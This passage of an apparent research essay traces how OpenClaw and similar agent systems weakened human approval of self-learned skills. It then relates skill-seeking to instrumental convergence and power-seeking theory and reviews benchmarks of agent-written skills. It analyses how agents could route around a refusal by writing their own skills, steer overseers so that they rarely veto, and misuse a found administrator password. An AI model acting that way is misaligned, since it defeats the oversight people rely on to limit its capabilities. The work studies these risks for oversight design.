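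| 9 September | A background review edited the agent's skills directly. |
| Test version, 15 October | Proposals disappeared. Changes took effect at once and users could undo them. |
| 28 November | Changes still took effect at once, and users could choose drafts for background learning. |

In May the feature was an experimental plugin. OpenClaw's *Skill workshop plugin* lists three ways it found something to save. The agent could suggest a skill, the software could spot phrases such as "from now on" in a user's message, or a separate run of the model could review the recent conversation. That run had no tools and could only return a proposal. A scanner quarantined any proposal that, for example, told the agent to ignore earlier instructions or appeared to send private settings over the network. It only warned about commands that deleted files in bulk. The maintainers advised against saving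 skills automatically if the agent handled untrusted input or many people shared its skills.

By 31 May, Skill Workshop was built into OpenClaw. Under the rules in *Skill Workshop*, the agent's draft went into a file called PROPOSAL.md, which agents don't load, and became a SKILL.md only when somebody applied it. Applying it ran the scanner again and, before making the change, saved the information needed to reverse it. If a skill changed after the agent drafted an update to it, the proposal became stale and nobody could apply it.

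The maintainers defended this design in a 3 June blog post, also titled OpenClaw's *Skill Workshop*. They argued that a user can ignore one bad answer, but a bad skill can repeat its mistake in all the work that follows. They wanted people to see and revise a draft before it changed future runs. This argument applies equally to honest and hijacked agents because it depends on how long a skill lasts, not on who wrote it. It is also a stronger argument for review than the one about malware, since it covers skills that are merely wrong.

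By the 15 July edition of OpenClaw's *Skill Workshop*, six weeks later, the prompt was optional. An agent could draft a proposal and apply it, though the background reviewer still could not apply anything. Users could use a setting to restore the prompt, which showed the proposal's description, size and number of supporting files. To read the text, they had to open the proposal separately. If nobody answered before the prompt expired, the proposal stayed pending.

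The maintainers come closest to giving a reason in one line of OpenClaw's *v2026.8.1*, "Remove redundant Skill Workshop approval prompts by default". A prompt is redundant when a user has just typed "apply the morning-catchup proposal", because the user would be giving the same consent twice. But the new default also covered an agent applying a proposal that nobody had asked it to apply, and in that case the prompt was the user's only chance to approve or refuse. The same release turned on automatic learning for new installations, but kept one restriction that Hermes does not impose. Automatic learning could suggest changes to skills that people had written but couldn't make them.

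Review weakened further in September. According to OpenClaw's *Self-learning and approval settings*, as of 9 September, the background reviewer edited skills with ordinary file tools. Those edits skipped the proposal scanner and left no saved version to restore, and the maintainers told users to rely on backups. Repairs the agent made during a conversation still went through the scanner. At about the same time, OpenClaw's *v2026.9.3* began sharing each agent's learned skills across its workspaces, so a procedure the agent saved in one project was available to it in the next.

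By October, a user who wanted to approve every background change had to set two options. ClawDocs' *Skill Workshop*, part of a third-party guide, explains that in version 2026.10.4 the approval setting applied only to proposals, and the default mode made direct edits without creating proposals. The test version published on 15 October removed both options, along with proposals. When a user who had chosen proposals upgraded and ran OpenClaw's repair command, the command switched learning off and archived the waiting drafts without installing them, so the agent didn't gain permission to write unreviewed.

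The late-November rules restore some of what was removed in September. According to OpenClaw's *Self-learning*, a background review starts after ten passes through the agent's loop and a short idle period. The review works from a copy of the conversation, can use only the tool for managing skills, and makes at most one change. It ignores facts about a single request, and most reviews change nothing.

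When a review changes a skill, OpenClaw first saves the previous version, then shows a "Learned" row with an Undo button in its control panel. By default it sends no notice to the messaging channel where the conversation took place, and it never sends one to Slack, so someone who talks to the agent only through Slack would have to open the control panel to learn of the change. According to OpenClaw's *Skill Workshop*, as of 28 November, a critical scanner finding now blocks the write. OpenClaw also archives any learned skill that goes unused for 30 days.

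Users can again choose drafts, but only for background reviews. They aren't notified of new drafts, so they have to open a list or type a command that has the agent read the drafts, recommend which to keep, and ask before saving any. Each agent can have at most 50 drafts waiting, and reviews stop saving new ones when it reaches that limit. In this mode, the agent can still write a skill directly when a user asks for one.

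Administrators can also give an OpenClaw agent an allowlist, a list of the skills it may use. OpenClaw exempts learned skills from this list, so an agent allowed five named skills can also use any it writes. An administrator has to archive a learned skill to remove it, or switch off the Workshop to remove them all. The maintainers explain how to undo a change in their documentation of the newer design, but they don't answer their argument from June that a bad skill can repeat its mistake before anyone corrects it.

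### What the four designs hold back

These systems use four basic designs, often in combination. The designs differ in what they withhold from the agent and in what happens if nobody pays attention.

| Design | Where it appears | What it holds back | If nobody responds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Approval before effect | NanoClaw's cards, pnpm's links | New connections, lasting packages, skills from packages | The agent goes without |
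| Staged drafts | Hermes with write approval on, OpenClaw's drafts | The saved procedure | The draft waits |
| Undo afterwards | OpenClaw's default | Nothing in advance | The skill stays in use |
| Automatic scanning | Hermes's installations, OpenClaw's writes | Content that matches a dangerous pattern | Anything else goes through |

The difference matters in the insurance office from earlier, whose manager wants a member of staff to complete every claim form. Suppose she never installs a form-filling skill, and the agent works out the procedure itself. It finds the blank fields, writes a short script and fills in a form correctly.

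A scanner wouldn't help her, for the same reason a security review of the installed skill wouldn't have. A scanner limits only content, and only the kinds its developers thought to look for.

With undo, the agent can use the skill from its next turn. If the office handles 20 claims a day and the manager first notices the change after five working days, the agent may have completed 100 forms using the changed skill. Pressing Undo restores the earlier version of a skill, or archives a new one, but it doesn't recall those forms. Undo can therefore limit how long a mistake lasts only once somebody looks. OpenClaw also keeps only the newest ten versions of each skill, so frequent small edits could push out the version the manager wants.

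Staging a draft stops the procedure from carrying over to later sessions, and the manager can read the draft, reject it and explain to the staff why. But the agent has already filled in the first form, because it learned the procedure by doing the task, and it may work the procedure out again tomorrow. Suppose it gets half of all forms right when it starts from nothing and nine in ten with the saved skill. Over 200 forms, her rejection means about 100 correct ones instead of 180. Removing that uplift limits how well the agent performs, but the agent can still fill in forms. The manager needs a different rule if she wants to prevent it from ever completing one.

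Requiring approval before a change takes effect can hold back more, depending on what needs approval. If the agent had needed a JavaScript package to write into PDFs, NanoClaw would have let it install one for the session. The agent could then have saved the steps to memory and reinstalled the package each morning, so refusing a lasting installation would have slowed it down only a little. But if completed forms go to the insurer through an online service that the agent can't reach any other way, refusing the connection stops it from submitting anything, however well it fills in the fields.

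Hermes also partly separates the two decisions. According to Nous Research, a skill can declare that it needs a key to an outside service, and Hermes asks the user for the key when the skill first loads. The user can decline and still keep the skill, accepting K but refusing part of A. But once the user supplies the key, the skill's scripts can use it without asking again.

The designs also differ in what a person approves. In the version of OpenClaw that used proposals, a decision covered one revision, and later revisions had to be reviewed again. A pnpm approval covers a package and all its future skills, so a package with one modest skill today may contain six next month. Only approvals tied to the content can therefore set a lasting limit on what an agent knows how to do.

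### Why writing gets less scrutiny than installing

NanoClaw, Hermes and OpenClaw, the three systems that run agents, all let some new know-how written by the agent take effect by default without a person's approval. For material from outside, NanoClaw shows an approval card and Hermes runs a scan. OpenClaw's allowlists apply to other people's skills but not to the agent's own. pnpm handles only packages and leaves alone any skill it didn't link.

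The pattern makes sense if the danger is a malicious stranger. An outside skill's author may want to steal something, while the agent's own skill came out of work the user had asked for. Asking for approval every time would also interrupt people often, since these agents are supposed to learn from ordinary tasks. But whether an agent wrote a skill is a weak guide to where its ideas came from, as two Hermes commands show. If a user installs a skill from a web address, Hermes treats it as coming from an unknown source and scans it. If the user instead points the `/learn` command at a web page, the agent reads the page and writes a skill based on it, which counts as the agent's own work and needs no approval by default. This is less risky than a direct download, because the user asked for the skill and the agent is supposed to distil the page rather than copy it. But a misleading instruction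 on the page could still end up in the skill, and the install check would not be run on it.

The asymmetry is harder to justify when a person wants to limit the agent's capability. An installed form-filling skill and an equivalent one the agent writes itself raise the same concern, that the agent can now complete forms reliably. The default settings let her approve or refuse the installed skill but at best inform her of the self-written one. How much this weakens her control depends on whether agents can write skills as good as the ones they would install.

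The evidence for a general pattern is modest. pnpm doesn't run agents, so the comparison between installing and writing rests on three systems. Those three may not be independent, since Hermes and OpenClaw both have a background review and a `/learn` command. Claude Code also writes down know-how during ordinary work, by saving a verified way to run a program as a skill. These examples don't show how common the arrangement is across the industry. Hermes and OpenClaw also let an organisation that manages agents for its staff choose stricter settings.

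The documents describe what the software is meant to do, not how many users turn write approval on or read the drafts that pile up. Settings also change quickly. OpenClaw's users could choose to review background learning in September, lost the option in the October test version, and had it back by late November. We can safely conclude that at least some deployed agents add to their own know-how without asking anyone, because their makers document this as the default. A claim about what most agents do would need a wider survey, with a date attached.

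## Why an agent might seek new skills: the instrumental convergence argument

Agents in Hermes and OpenClaw write skills because their makers built them to. Since at least 2008, some computer scientists and philosophers have argued that nearly any competent agent would also have reasons of its own to become more capable, whatever its job. If they are right, an agent has reason to get a skill another way when a person refuses it.

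The instrumental convergence argument depends on the difference between final and instrumental goals. An agent pursues a final goal for its own sake, and an instrumental goal because it helps with something else. If one person saves for a house and another for a boat, their final goals differ, but both have money as an instrumental goal. Instrumental convergence is the thesis that agents with very different final goals have reason to pursue some of the same instrumental ones.

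### Omohundro's drives and Bostrom's five goals

Omohundro (2008), in *The Basic AI Drives*, argued that an AI system with a harmless goal can still behave harmfully. His opening example is a chess-playing robot. Unless its designers take special precautions, he wrote, it will resist being turned off, break into other machines to copy itself, and try to acquire resources. Nobody needs to program these behaviours, because they help the robot win. It can't play if it is turned off, and it will probably win more games with more computing power. Omohundro called such behaviours drives, meaning "tendencies which will be present unless explicitly counteracted". He discussed self-improvement first, and also discussed protecting the system's goals from modification, protecting the system itself, and acquiring resources.

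Bostrom's *The Superintelligent Will* (2012) divided the idea into two theses. The orthogonality thesis holds that more or less any level of intelligence can go with more or less any final goal, so an extremely capable agent might care only about counting grains of sand. That alone would make capable agents hard to predict. The instrumental convergence thesis makes prediction easier. It holds that certain instrumental goals would raise an agent's chance of success for a wide range of final goals and situations, so many intelligent agents are likely to pursue them. Bostrom disliked the word "drive" for these goals because it suggests an urge. He noted that people file tax returns to avoid trouble that would get in the way of their other aims, and nobody would normally call that a drive.

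Bostrom discusses five convergent goals. The last column of the table applies them to an agent that runs on a language model.

| Goal | Why it helps with most final goals | What it could mean for a deployed agent |
|---|---|---|
| Self-preservation | An agent that still exists can still act | Keeping its own process running |
| Goal-content integrity | An agent that keeps its goal will go on pursuing it | Protecting its standing instructions from edits |
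| Cognitive enhancement | Better reasoning and information improve decisions | A skill that explains which method suits a task |
| Technological perfection | Better tools get more out of the same inputs | A script that does fifteen steps in one call |
| Resource acquisition | Most projects use up time, energy, materials or money | Credentials, computing power, a budget |

A skill usually falls under cognitive enhancement or technological perfection, two of the instrumental goals Bostrom lists. The flood-risk skill in SkillsBench fits the first, because it gave agents information about which statistical distribution to use. The script that extracts the fields of a PDF fits the second, because it lets an agent do an old job more efficiently. Bostrom mentioned skills only in passing, when he suggested that advanced software agents might one day swap memories and download skills.

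Know-how and resources have different natural limits. Bostrom points out that knowledge takes effort to acquire and space to store, and that an agent with reliable expert advice may need little of its own. His example is the larva of the sea squirt, which digests part of its brain once it has fixed itself to a rock. Skills have similar drawbacks. Each installed skill takes up part of the agent's context window, and irrelevant ones lowered Claude's pass rate in Liu and colleagues' tests. An unused password or a larger budget doesn't clutter the context window this way. Bostrom argues that even an agent that wanted exactly 32 paperclips could use extra resources to keep rechecking its count, if they were free and it had no better use for them. For an ordinary agent, the main limit on acquiring resources is that they belong to somebody else.

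Skills and resources also make each other more valuable. Bostrom observes that a resource's worth depends on the technology available to use it. In the earlier example of the online shop, an agent that already had the instructions gained twice as much from the connection as an agent without them. A person who approves a harmless set of instructions may therefore give the agent a stronger reason to ask for a credential later. If the aim is to limit capability, the request for the credential deserves closer review, because an agent may be able to work out instructions for itself but can't get into an account if the owner won't grant access.

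### When seeking a skill pays

Suppose a skill helps with 3 in 10 of the tasks an agent might face. If the agent faces one task, there is a 30 per cent chance that the skill will help. If it faces five independent tasks, the chance that the skill will help with at least one is 1 − 0.7⁵, or about 83 per cent. This holds even if the agent doesn't know what the tasks will be, which is the core of the convergence argument. The more tasks an agent expects to face, the more likely it is that something generally useful will help with at least one of them.

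Being useful doesn't make a skill worth seeking, because asking has a cost. The agent may have to wait for an answer, interrupt the user or use up some of the user's patience. Let p be the share of tasks that the skill helps with, u its uplift on those tasks, n the number of tasks ahead and c the cost of asking, measured in finished tasks. Asking in advance pays when

n × p × u > c

Suppose the skill raises the success rate from 50 to 90 per cent on the tasks it helps with, so u is 0.4, and asking reduces the agent's output by 0.3 of a finished task. The expected gain is then 0.12 of a task for each task ahead. With two tasks ahead the agent gains 0.24, which is less than it loses by asking, and with three it gains 0.36, which is more. It should therefore ask only if it has at least three tasks ahead. If the person refuses half of all requests, it needs at least six.

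The agent can often do better by waiting. Suppose it recognises a task that calls for the skill and can ask at that point, losing the same 0.3 as if it had asked at the start. Over five tasks it gets the full benefit of 0.6, but loses the 0.3 only if the need arises, which happens 83 per cent of the time. Its expected net gain is about 0.35, compared with 0.30 if it asks at the start. An agent whose only aim is to finish its work would therefore ask only when it needs a skill, as long as it loses no more by asking late than by asking early.

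Asking late is often more burdensome, because the user may be asleep or the deadline may be an hour away. With five tasks ahead, asking in advance is better if a late request is more than about 20 per cent more burdensome than an early one. With 20 tasks ahead, the agent is almost certain to need the skill, so asking in advance is better even if a late request is only a tenth of a per cent more burdensome. So a long-running agent has a reason to collect skills before any task requires them, even though it values them only as a means.

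If the agent can write an equally good skill without asking anyone, using 0.1 of a task's effort, it comes out ahead on the first task because the skill saves 0.12. An approval prompt that covers only installation would then push the agent towards writing its own skills. But if each skill in the library distracts the agent enough to lose 0.01 of a task on every job, a skill that helps with one task in fifty isn't worth having, because it adds only 0.008 per job on average. A sensible agent would therefore collect broadly useful skills and ignore most of a registry.

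This argument assumes that the agent cares about later tasks. If its goal covers only its current task, n is 1, however many tasks its owner has planned.

### What the power-seeking theorems prove

In 2021 the AI researcher Alexander Turner and colleagues published theorems intended to put part of this argument on a mathematical footing. Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, sets out their model in detail before criticising what others draw from it. In the model, an agent moves among a finite number of states, each of which pays a reward. Later rewards count for less, by a factor γ between 0 and 1 for every step of delay. Turner and colleagues define the power of a state s as

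Power(s, γ) = ((1 − γ) / γ) × E[V\*(s, γ) − R(s)]

Power in this sense is how well an agent could do from a given position, averaged over the different things it might want. V\* is the highest total discounted reward the agent could collect starting from s. The definition subtracts R(s), the reward for already being in s, because power should concern the future. E is the average over all the rewards the agent might have, weighted by probability. The fraction at the front stops the quantity from growing without limit as γ approaches 1.

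The proofs work by counting rearrangements of rewards. Suppose an agent can either switch itself off for good or step to one of two spots in a room and stay there. The rewards 1, 2 and 3 can be assigned to these three end states in six ways. Being off has the highest reward in two of the six, and one of the spots in the room does in the other four. An observer who has no idea which assignment is real should therefore expect the agent to enter the room.

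Turner and colleagues generalise this to much larger environments. Suppose two actions lead to different regions, each action is the only way into its region, and the possible futures in one region include a relabelled copy of all those in the other. Then for every discount factor, at least as many rearrangements of the rewards favour the larger region as favour the smaller. Shutdown usually leads to a single state that the agent can never leave, so it tends to be the less favoured option. From this, Turner and colleagues conjecture, but don't prove, that agents that care enough about the distant future will tend to accumulate resources at the expense of others.

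These theorems apply more directly to access than to skills, because they describe an agent that already follows the best possible policy and so needs no instructions. Sutton, Precup and Singh's result about options supports the same conclusion. A new credential can let an agent reach states it couldn't reach before. A real agent may need a page on flood statistics to succeed, even though the page doesn't make any new states reachable.

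Tarsney (2025), in *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, offers a model with more room for know-how. He represents an agent's situation as a tree of choices and chance events, and measures power by the set of lotteries the agent can bring about, where a lottery gives each final outcome a probability. The agent maximises expected utility, but an observer would have to guess its utilities at random, with no outcome favoured in advance. If one branch contains every lottery in another and more, the agent is more likely to take the larger branch. If the larger set extends the smaller in every direction, the agent is practically certain to take it, and will accept some small risk of a bad outcome to get there.

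Information fits this model because an agent can always ignore what it learns, so information that takes no resources to acquire never reduces the agent's options. A skill that took no resources to acquire or keep would count as this kind of information, but real skills do require resources.

### From useful to pursued

Bostrom's definition combines the claim that certain things would raise an agent's chance of success with the claim that agents are likely to pursue those things. Thorstad separates the two with an example. Money would help a philosopher achieve many of his goals, but he wouldn't rob a bank for it, even if he could get away with it, because he also values other people's welfare, fairness and the law. Agents have several goals at once, and something that serves one may conflict with another.

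Thorstad mainly disputes the much stronger claim that many intelligent agents would pursue such goals far enough to disempower humanity permanently. He thinks arguments for catastrophe need this claim, but whether approval limits an agent's growth doesn't depend on it. An office agent that installs a few dozen unapproved skills has disempowered nobody, but it has still made the approval process pointless. The weaker claim that agents pursue such goals to an ordinary degree is usually enough to worry the office manager, and Thorstad grants that most of us sometimes pursue money and other forms of power.

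His criticism of the counting method matters more here. He replaces the single shutdown state in Turner and colleagues' model with Dreamland, a large network of states that an agent can enter but never leave, where it does only harmless things such as counting sheep. If Dreamland is large enough, the same theorem implies that most reward functions favour going there. Designers could then make any dangerous agent safe by telling it about Dreamland. If that seems absurd because a sophisticated agent would see that all of Dreamland's states amount to much the same thing, then counting states is a poor way to predict its behaviour. Likewise, a skill registry with thousands of entries offers more options than one working login to the company's bank account, but it doesn't follow that an agent would prefer the registry.

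Thorstad also doubts that it matters what an agent would do if its values were rearranged. He values helping an old lady across the street far above robbing her. There are many more ways to harm her than to help her, so most rearrangements of his values would favour a crime. This doesn't mean he came close to being a criminal, because his upbringing shaped his values, just as training shapes an agent's.

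This is a fair objection to treating an agent's goals as random, but it doesn't show that training makes agents less inclined to seek skills. Developers train agents to finish long tasks with tools, and some harnesses include instructions to save whatever worked. The resulting goals could favour gathering know-how more strongly than random goals would. Tarsney doesn't claim that real agents will have random goals. He calls convergence a "default tendency" that developers may or may not find easy to remove.

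The philosopher Dmitri Gallow assumes for the sake of argument that an agent's desires are random, and still finds less convergence than Bostrom did. According to the summary in *The Veto Variable* (Clark 2026), Gallow finds biases towards keeping one's desires unchanged and towards choices that allow more choices later, but he wouldn't give better than even odds that such an agent promotes its own survival. Seeking skills comes closest to the second bias, since a new ability can open up new choices, but such a bias only shifts the odds somewhat. In a passage that Tarsney quotes, Gallow also warns against defining power as the ability to pursue one's ends without cost, because that makes power valuable by definition and the convergence thesis uninteresting. Tarsney answers that his own results are elementary but informative, since they imply that an agent may give something up or take a risk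 to gain power.

Tarsney is more worried that his results rarely apply, because real choices involve trade-offs and few options contain everything that another offers. He proves that no measure of power can rank every pair of situations and still predict what an agent with unknown goals is likely to choose. In the four-outcome version of the choice he uses in the proof, one branch lets the agent rule out any one outcome and leaves the other three equally likely. The other branch lets it pick one outcome to have a probability of one half, while the rest have one sixth each.

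| What the agent wants | Chance of a good outcome if it rules one out | Chance of a good outcome if it boosts one |
|---|---|---|
| Any outcome except one | 100% | 83% |
| Only one of the four outcomes | 33% | 50% |

Suppose an agent can add only one skill. If it is easy to please, a skill for catching errors suits it, because it wants protection against the worst case. An agent that is hard to please wants a better chance at the best case, so a specialised technique suits it more. Someone who knows nothing about the two agents' goals can predict that both would like another skill, but not which one each would want.

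Tarsney thinks convergence is more predictive for agents that have a good chance of gaining near-absolute power, meaning the ability to bring about almost any outcome with near certainty. It may be relatively uninformative about agents in a crowded world, where pursuing power is risky and closes off other options. Today's office agents are in the second position. They answer to people who can switch them off, and they could lose the access they have by trying to take more.

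He also notes that one agent's power need not reduce another's. If a group of friends is so deferential that any one of them could choose everyone's pizza toppings, each has absolute power over the toppings. Know-how is often similar, because one agent can copy a skill without taking it from another. When agents want different things and won't give way, one agent's power does partly reduce another's, and credentials and budgets are more likely than know-how to cause such conflict.

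Other philosophers question the foundations of the argument. *Promotionalism, Orthogonality, and Instrumental Convergence* points out that Bostrom's argument needs an account of what it is to promote a goal. *A Timing Problem for Instrumental Convergence* argues that instrumental rationality doesn't require an agent to preserve its goals. If so, goal-content integrity would come off Bostrom's list, but the case for seeking better tools and information wouldn't change.

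### A person's veto as a cost

An agent that has reason to seek a skill may also have reason to oppose a person's power to refuse it. Clark argues that, under certain conditions, any human power to override an agent lowers the agent's expected success, almost regardless of its goal. Let X\* be how much of its goal the agent would expect to achieve if nobody ever intervened, and d the expected loss from intervention. The agent can then expect to achieve X\* − d. If people intervene with probability v, and an intervention reduces what the agent achieves by L on average, d is v × L.

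If an agent has 100 invoices to process and a 10 per cent chance of being stopped by somebody, and being stopped means losing 60 invoices on average, the veto reduces the number it can expect to process by six. Halving the chance of being stopped would raise that number by three. Clark lists four ways an agent could respond to the veto: comply, make itself indispensable, influence the people who hold the veto, or remove them.

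The agent's choice of response depends on what it would lose by each one. Clark shows that if a response uses up a fixed amount c and works with probability q, it can't benefit the agent once d is below c / q. If influencing the overseers would set the invoice agent back the equivalent of four invoices and work half the time, the threshold is eight. The agent loses only six to the veto, so it does better to comply. An agent therefore has little reason to work around an overseer who seldom intervenes and does little damage when she does.

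An agent has reason to avoid a human veto only if it treats its goal as settled and expects that being overruled would neither tell it anything about what it should be doing nor correct its mistakes. If it thinks people might catch its errors, the veto can help it more than it hinders it. It is reasonable for an agent to think this about skills, since even curated skills worsened performance on some of Li and colleagues' tasks. A well-informed agent would therefore value a reviewer who could tell good skills from bad ones.

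A goal that includes human welfare doesn't fully solve the problem. Clark argues that such a goal rules out getting rid of humanity, but not steering the few people who hold the veto so that they rarely use it. The veto would then exist in form only. A mild version of this could happen with skills. NanoClaw's approval card displays the agent's reason for its request, so an agent that learned which reasons get quick approval could be refused less often without changing the approval system.

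An approval prompt is only partly like Clark's veto, which is a power to change, cap or end the agent's goal, or to shut the agent down. Refusing a skill leaves the goal in place and withholds one means to it, so the agent usually loses less and, by Clark's reasoning, has less reason to avoid the refusal.

Clark replies to Gallow that his own result doesn't depend on drawing goals at random, because it follows from the fact that most goals take time and need the agent to keep working on them. He concedes that the result shows the agent has an incentive but not how strong it is, so it can't be used to predict what the agent will do. He also says it is contested how many agents have settled goals of this kind.

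### What current agents do

Evidence about real agents is more limited than the theory. Clark thinks researchers have proved or measured power-seeking only in limited settings: agents with optimal policies, agents that learn some goal compatible with their training, and small simulated grid worlds. He considers it an open question whether frontier models internally represent shutdown as something to avoid. He also mentions Turner's own warning that trained systems don't necessarily optimise the reward developers used to train them, which weakens any inference from the 2021 theorems to a language model.

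The closest parallel to skill-hoarding in these discussions comes from a simple game. Thorstad describes an agent that researchers trained to open chests with keys. It came to value collecting keys almost as an end in itself, and in levels with plenty of keys it gathered them and ignored the chests. Thorstad doubts that language models would make the same mistake, since any of them can explain why keys are useless without chests. He asked OpenAI's GPT-4o whether it would only collect keys, and it said no. But an answer in a chat is weak evidence of what a model does during a long task, when nobody has asked it about its priorities.

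Claude often left skills unopened in Liu and colleagues' tests, which suggests that agents are more likely to neglect skills than to hoard them. This is weak evidence about whether agents would hoard skills, however, because each run of a SkillsBench task gives the agent no later task to prepare for and so, by the arithmetic above, no reason to collect extra ones. The benchmark also doesn't measure whether an agent would collect skills beyond those its task calls for.

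The growing skill libraries in Hermes and OpenClaw don't show whether agents seek skills unprompted either, because the software tells the model to save skills. To test this, an experimenter would have to remove those instructions, offer the agent a registry of skills, and vary how much future work it expects. If the agent took more skills when it expected 20 tasks than when it expected one, it would be behaving as the convergence argument predicts. If it also took skills that could help with none of its expected tasks, it would be collecting skills as the game agent collected keys.

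A similar test applies to resources. Suppose an agent has to update one customer's record, finds an administrator's password in a settings file and uses it. This is a serious breach for the administrator whatever the reason, but the agent may have exceeded its permissions only because the ordinary login failed. Keeping the password for later, or creating a second account that the task doesn't require, would be better evidence than the breach itself that the agent values access in general.

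In the insurance office, one agent might ask for the PDF skill because a claim has arrived with a blank form attached. Another might ask because forms come up often and it expects to be there for years. The manager can't tell from the request which reason is behind it. She could learn more from a request that no current task explains, such as one for a payroll skill from an agent that only handles claims. Refusing that request wouldn't delay any current work, so she could turn down such requests as a rule without judging the skill.

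## Whether agents can write equivalents of the skills they would install

If the manager of the insurance office refuses the PDF skill, her agent might write its own. How much her refusal limits the agent then depends on how good the substitute is. Uplift doesn't measure this, because it compares an agent that has a skill with the same agent without one.

The effect of a refusal, R, is the agent's success rate with the installed skill minus its success rate with the best skill it can write itself. Write Kᵢ for the agent's know-how when it includes the installed skill, and Kₛ for its know-how when it includes the best self-written one. With the model, harness and access held fixed,

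R = P(M, H, Kᵢ, A) − P(M, H, Kₛ, A)

Suppose the agent fills in 50 per cent of forms correctly without a skill, 90 per cent with the installed skill and 85 per cent with its own. The installed skill has an uplift of 40 points, but refusing it lowers the agent's accuracy by only 5 points. If the agent's own skill also reached 90 per cent, R would be zero, and the refusal wouldn't limit the agent's capability. Access has to stay fixed in this comparison because an installed package might also contain a login to the insurer's website, which the agent can't write.

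An agent can also write no skill, or discard one that makes it worse. Its best option is therefore at least as good as working without a skill, so R can't be larger than the uplift. But this helps only if the agent can tell that its skill is bad, which generally requires trying the skill and checking the result.

### Skills written in one pass

Li and colleagues tested self-written skills on three of their SkillsBench configurations. In the first session, they gave an agent the task without the task's curated skills, plus an Anthropic skill that explains how to write skills. They told the agent to write skills for this type of task but not to solve it. In the second session, a new agent attempted the task with only those skills. The table gives the pass rates in per cent. Gemini CLI is Google's command-line harness.

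| Configuration | No skill | Self-written | Curated | Curated minus self-written |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code with Opus 4.7 | 43.0 | 34.9 | 61.2 | 26.3 |
| Codex with GPT-5.5 | 46.8 | 35.5 | 66.5 | 31.0 |
| Gemini CLI with Gemini 3.1 Pro | 36.0 | 24.5 | 60.8 | 36.3 |

The agents scored 8.1 to 11.5 points lower with their own skills than with none. If humans refuse the curated skills, an agent that keeps its own scores 26.3 to 36.3 points lower than it would with the curated ones, while an agent that uses no skills scores 18.2 to 24.8 points lower. Up to eight of the 261 self-written runs are missing for each configuration, which could account for about three points of the difference.

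Li and colleagues then read transcripts of runs where results had differed widely between conditions. In ten of the twelve they read from Codex and Gemini CLI, the second agent never opened or mentioned the skills the first had written. Those runs therefore can't be used to judge how good the skills were. Agents should find self-written skills more often in a product that lists them next to installed ones.

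With Claude Code, both sessions shared a single run, and writing the skill used up effort that the task needed. One task was to convert a 3D scene into another file format. The first agent produced a correct conversion and checked it, but left it in a temporary folder because its instructions were not to solve the task. The run ended while it was still writing SKILL.md, so it failed a task it was able to do.

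Some skills contained errors presented as fact. For a task about the mass of a scanned object, the first agent wrote that the scan's coordinates were in millimetres and built a conversion by a factor of 1,000 into a script. The second agent ran the script without questioning it and gave a mass that was wrong by three orders of magnitude. The curated skill included a warning against this assumption. The benchmark's test may also have been at fault, since its maintainers later changed it to accept the millimetre interpretation too. Still, nobody had tried the script on an object of known mass before an agent relied on it.

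The clearest win for a self-written skill came on a task to stop a web page's layout from shifting as it loaded. Claude Code passed every time with its own skill and never with the curated one. The agent that wrote the skill had worked in the same environment where a second agent would be graded using it, and the skill named the faulty components and the identifiers that the test checked for. Li and colleagues count this as a leaked answer, which is right for a benchmark of reusable skills. But an office that handles the same insurer's form every day would find a note on that form's quirks useful. Benchmarks that require general skills may therefore understate how well an agent can write skills for its own recurring work.

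Zhou, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Skill Generation Pipelines for LLM Agents*, tested skill writing on its own. Their benchmark, SkillGenBench, has 187 tasks that require know-how scattered through a code repository or a long document. They used five methods of writing skills, each with six different models, and gave the skills to an agent that always ran MiniMax-2.5. A task counted as solved if the agent succeeded in any of three tries. Without skills, it solved 13.8 per cent of the repository tasks and 23.4 per cent of the document tasks. With skills from the best method, it solved 14.4 and 25.0 per cent, averaged over the six models that wrote them. The other four methods averaged below the no-skill figure on both kinds of task. The 95 per cent confidence intervals on the overall scores are about five points either way, so the best method's lead may be due to chance.

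Useful skills existed for these tasks, because Zhou and colleagues accepted a task only if an agent could pass it with a reference skill. They generated the reference skills and refined them using repeated test results, whereas the five methods never saw the tests. Many of the failures look like ones a trial run would have revealed. In repository tasks, 53 per cent of wrong answers came from runtime errors or missing dependencies, and in tasks based on code documentation, 85 per cent came from a wrong interface or format. In tasks based on specialist documents such as rule books, most errors were misapplied rules or wrong figures. A program with such an error runs without an error message, so a trial helps only if someone knows the right answer.

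The methods generally did worse when they had to write skills before seeing the task, sometimes worse than with no skill. Zhou and colleagues compared the two conditions only on repository tasks and with only two of the models that wrote skills. If the pattern holds more widely, agents are worse at writing substitutes for skills they might need later than for skills they need now.

### Trying a skill out and revising it

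Two systems let an agent test what it writes, and both rely on a meta-skill, a skill for making other skills. In the earlier one, *SkillEvolver* (Zhang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026), an agent writes four different strategies for a task and gives each to a fresh agent to try. It compares the successes with the failures, writes a skill from the differences, and has a separate session check that the skill doesn't just copy details from the practice task. It then repeats the process once, with the fresh agents using the new skill.

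Tao, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Skill∞*, published in October, extended the idea so that the meta-skill can also be revised by the procedure it describes. The agent that follows the meta-skill, which they call the meta agent, runs the same model in the same harness as the agent that does the tasks, so no stronger model acts as teacher. It starts from a skill that names the task and gives only generic advice. It then works through six steps:

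1. It reads the record of earlier versions, their scores and the reasons for past choices.
2. It requests trial runs of the current version and reads the transcripts to find out why runs failed.
3. It drafts one or two new versions. With each it files a note on what it observed, what it changed, what it expects to happen and what result would prove it wrong.
4. It has the new versions scored.
5. It sends each one to a reviewer, a separate session that hasn't seen its reasoning. The reviewer rejects a version that changes nothing of substance, that agents never open or that nobody could use as written.
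6. It chooses which version to build on, and either stops or starts again. It can draft at most four new versions of each skill.

One task required an agent to export the parts of a 3D scene, both separately and merged into groups. With the starting skill, it failed every test run. In a practice run, all 60 separate parts passed but a merged file didn't. The meta agent concluded that the exporter had assigned parts to the wrong groups and ignored each group's position in the scene. It wrote a script to fix both errors, added the rules to SKILL.md and rewrote the description so that agents would know when to open the skill. With the revised skill, the agent passed all five test runs.

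The table gives pass rates on 83 SkillsBench tasks, each run five times with OpenAI's GPT-6 Luna in Codex. The last column is the pass rate with curated skills minus the row's pass rate, so it shows how much refusing the curated skills lowers the pass rate if the agent uses that row's method instead.

| What the agent had | Pass rate (%) | Effect of refusal (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Curated skills | 56.4 | n/a |
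| No skill | 45.5 | 10.9 |
| Skills it wrote in one pass | 42.9 | 13.5 |
| Skills written with Anthropic's skill-creator | 48.0 | 8.4 |
| SkillEvolver | 54.5 | 1.9 |
| Skill∞ with its original meta-skill | 55.9 | 0.5 |
| Skill∞ with its revised meta-skill | 60.7 | −4.3 |

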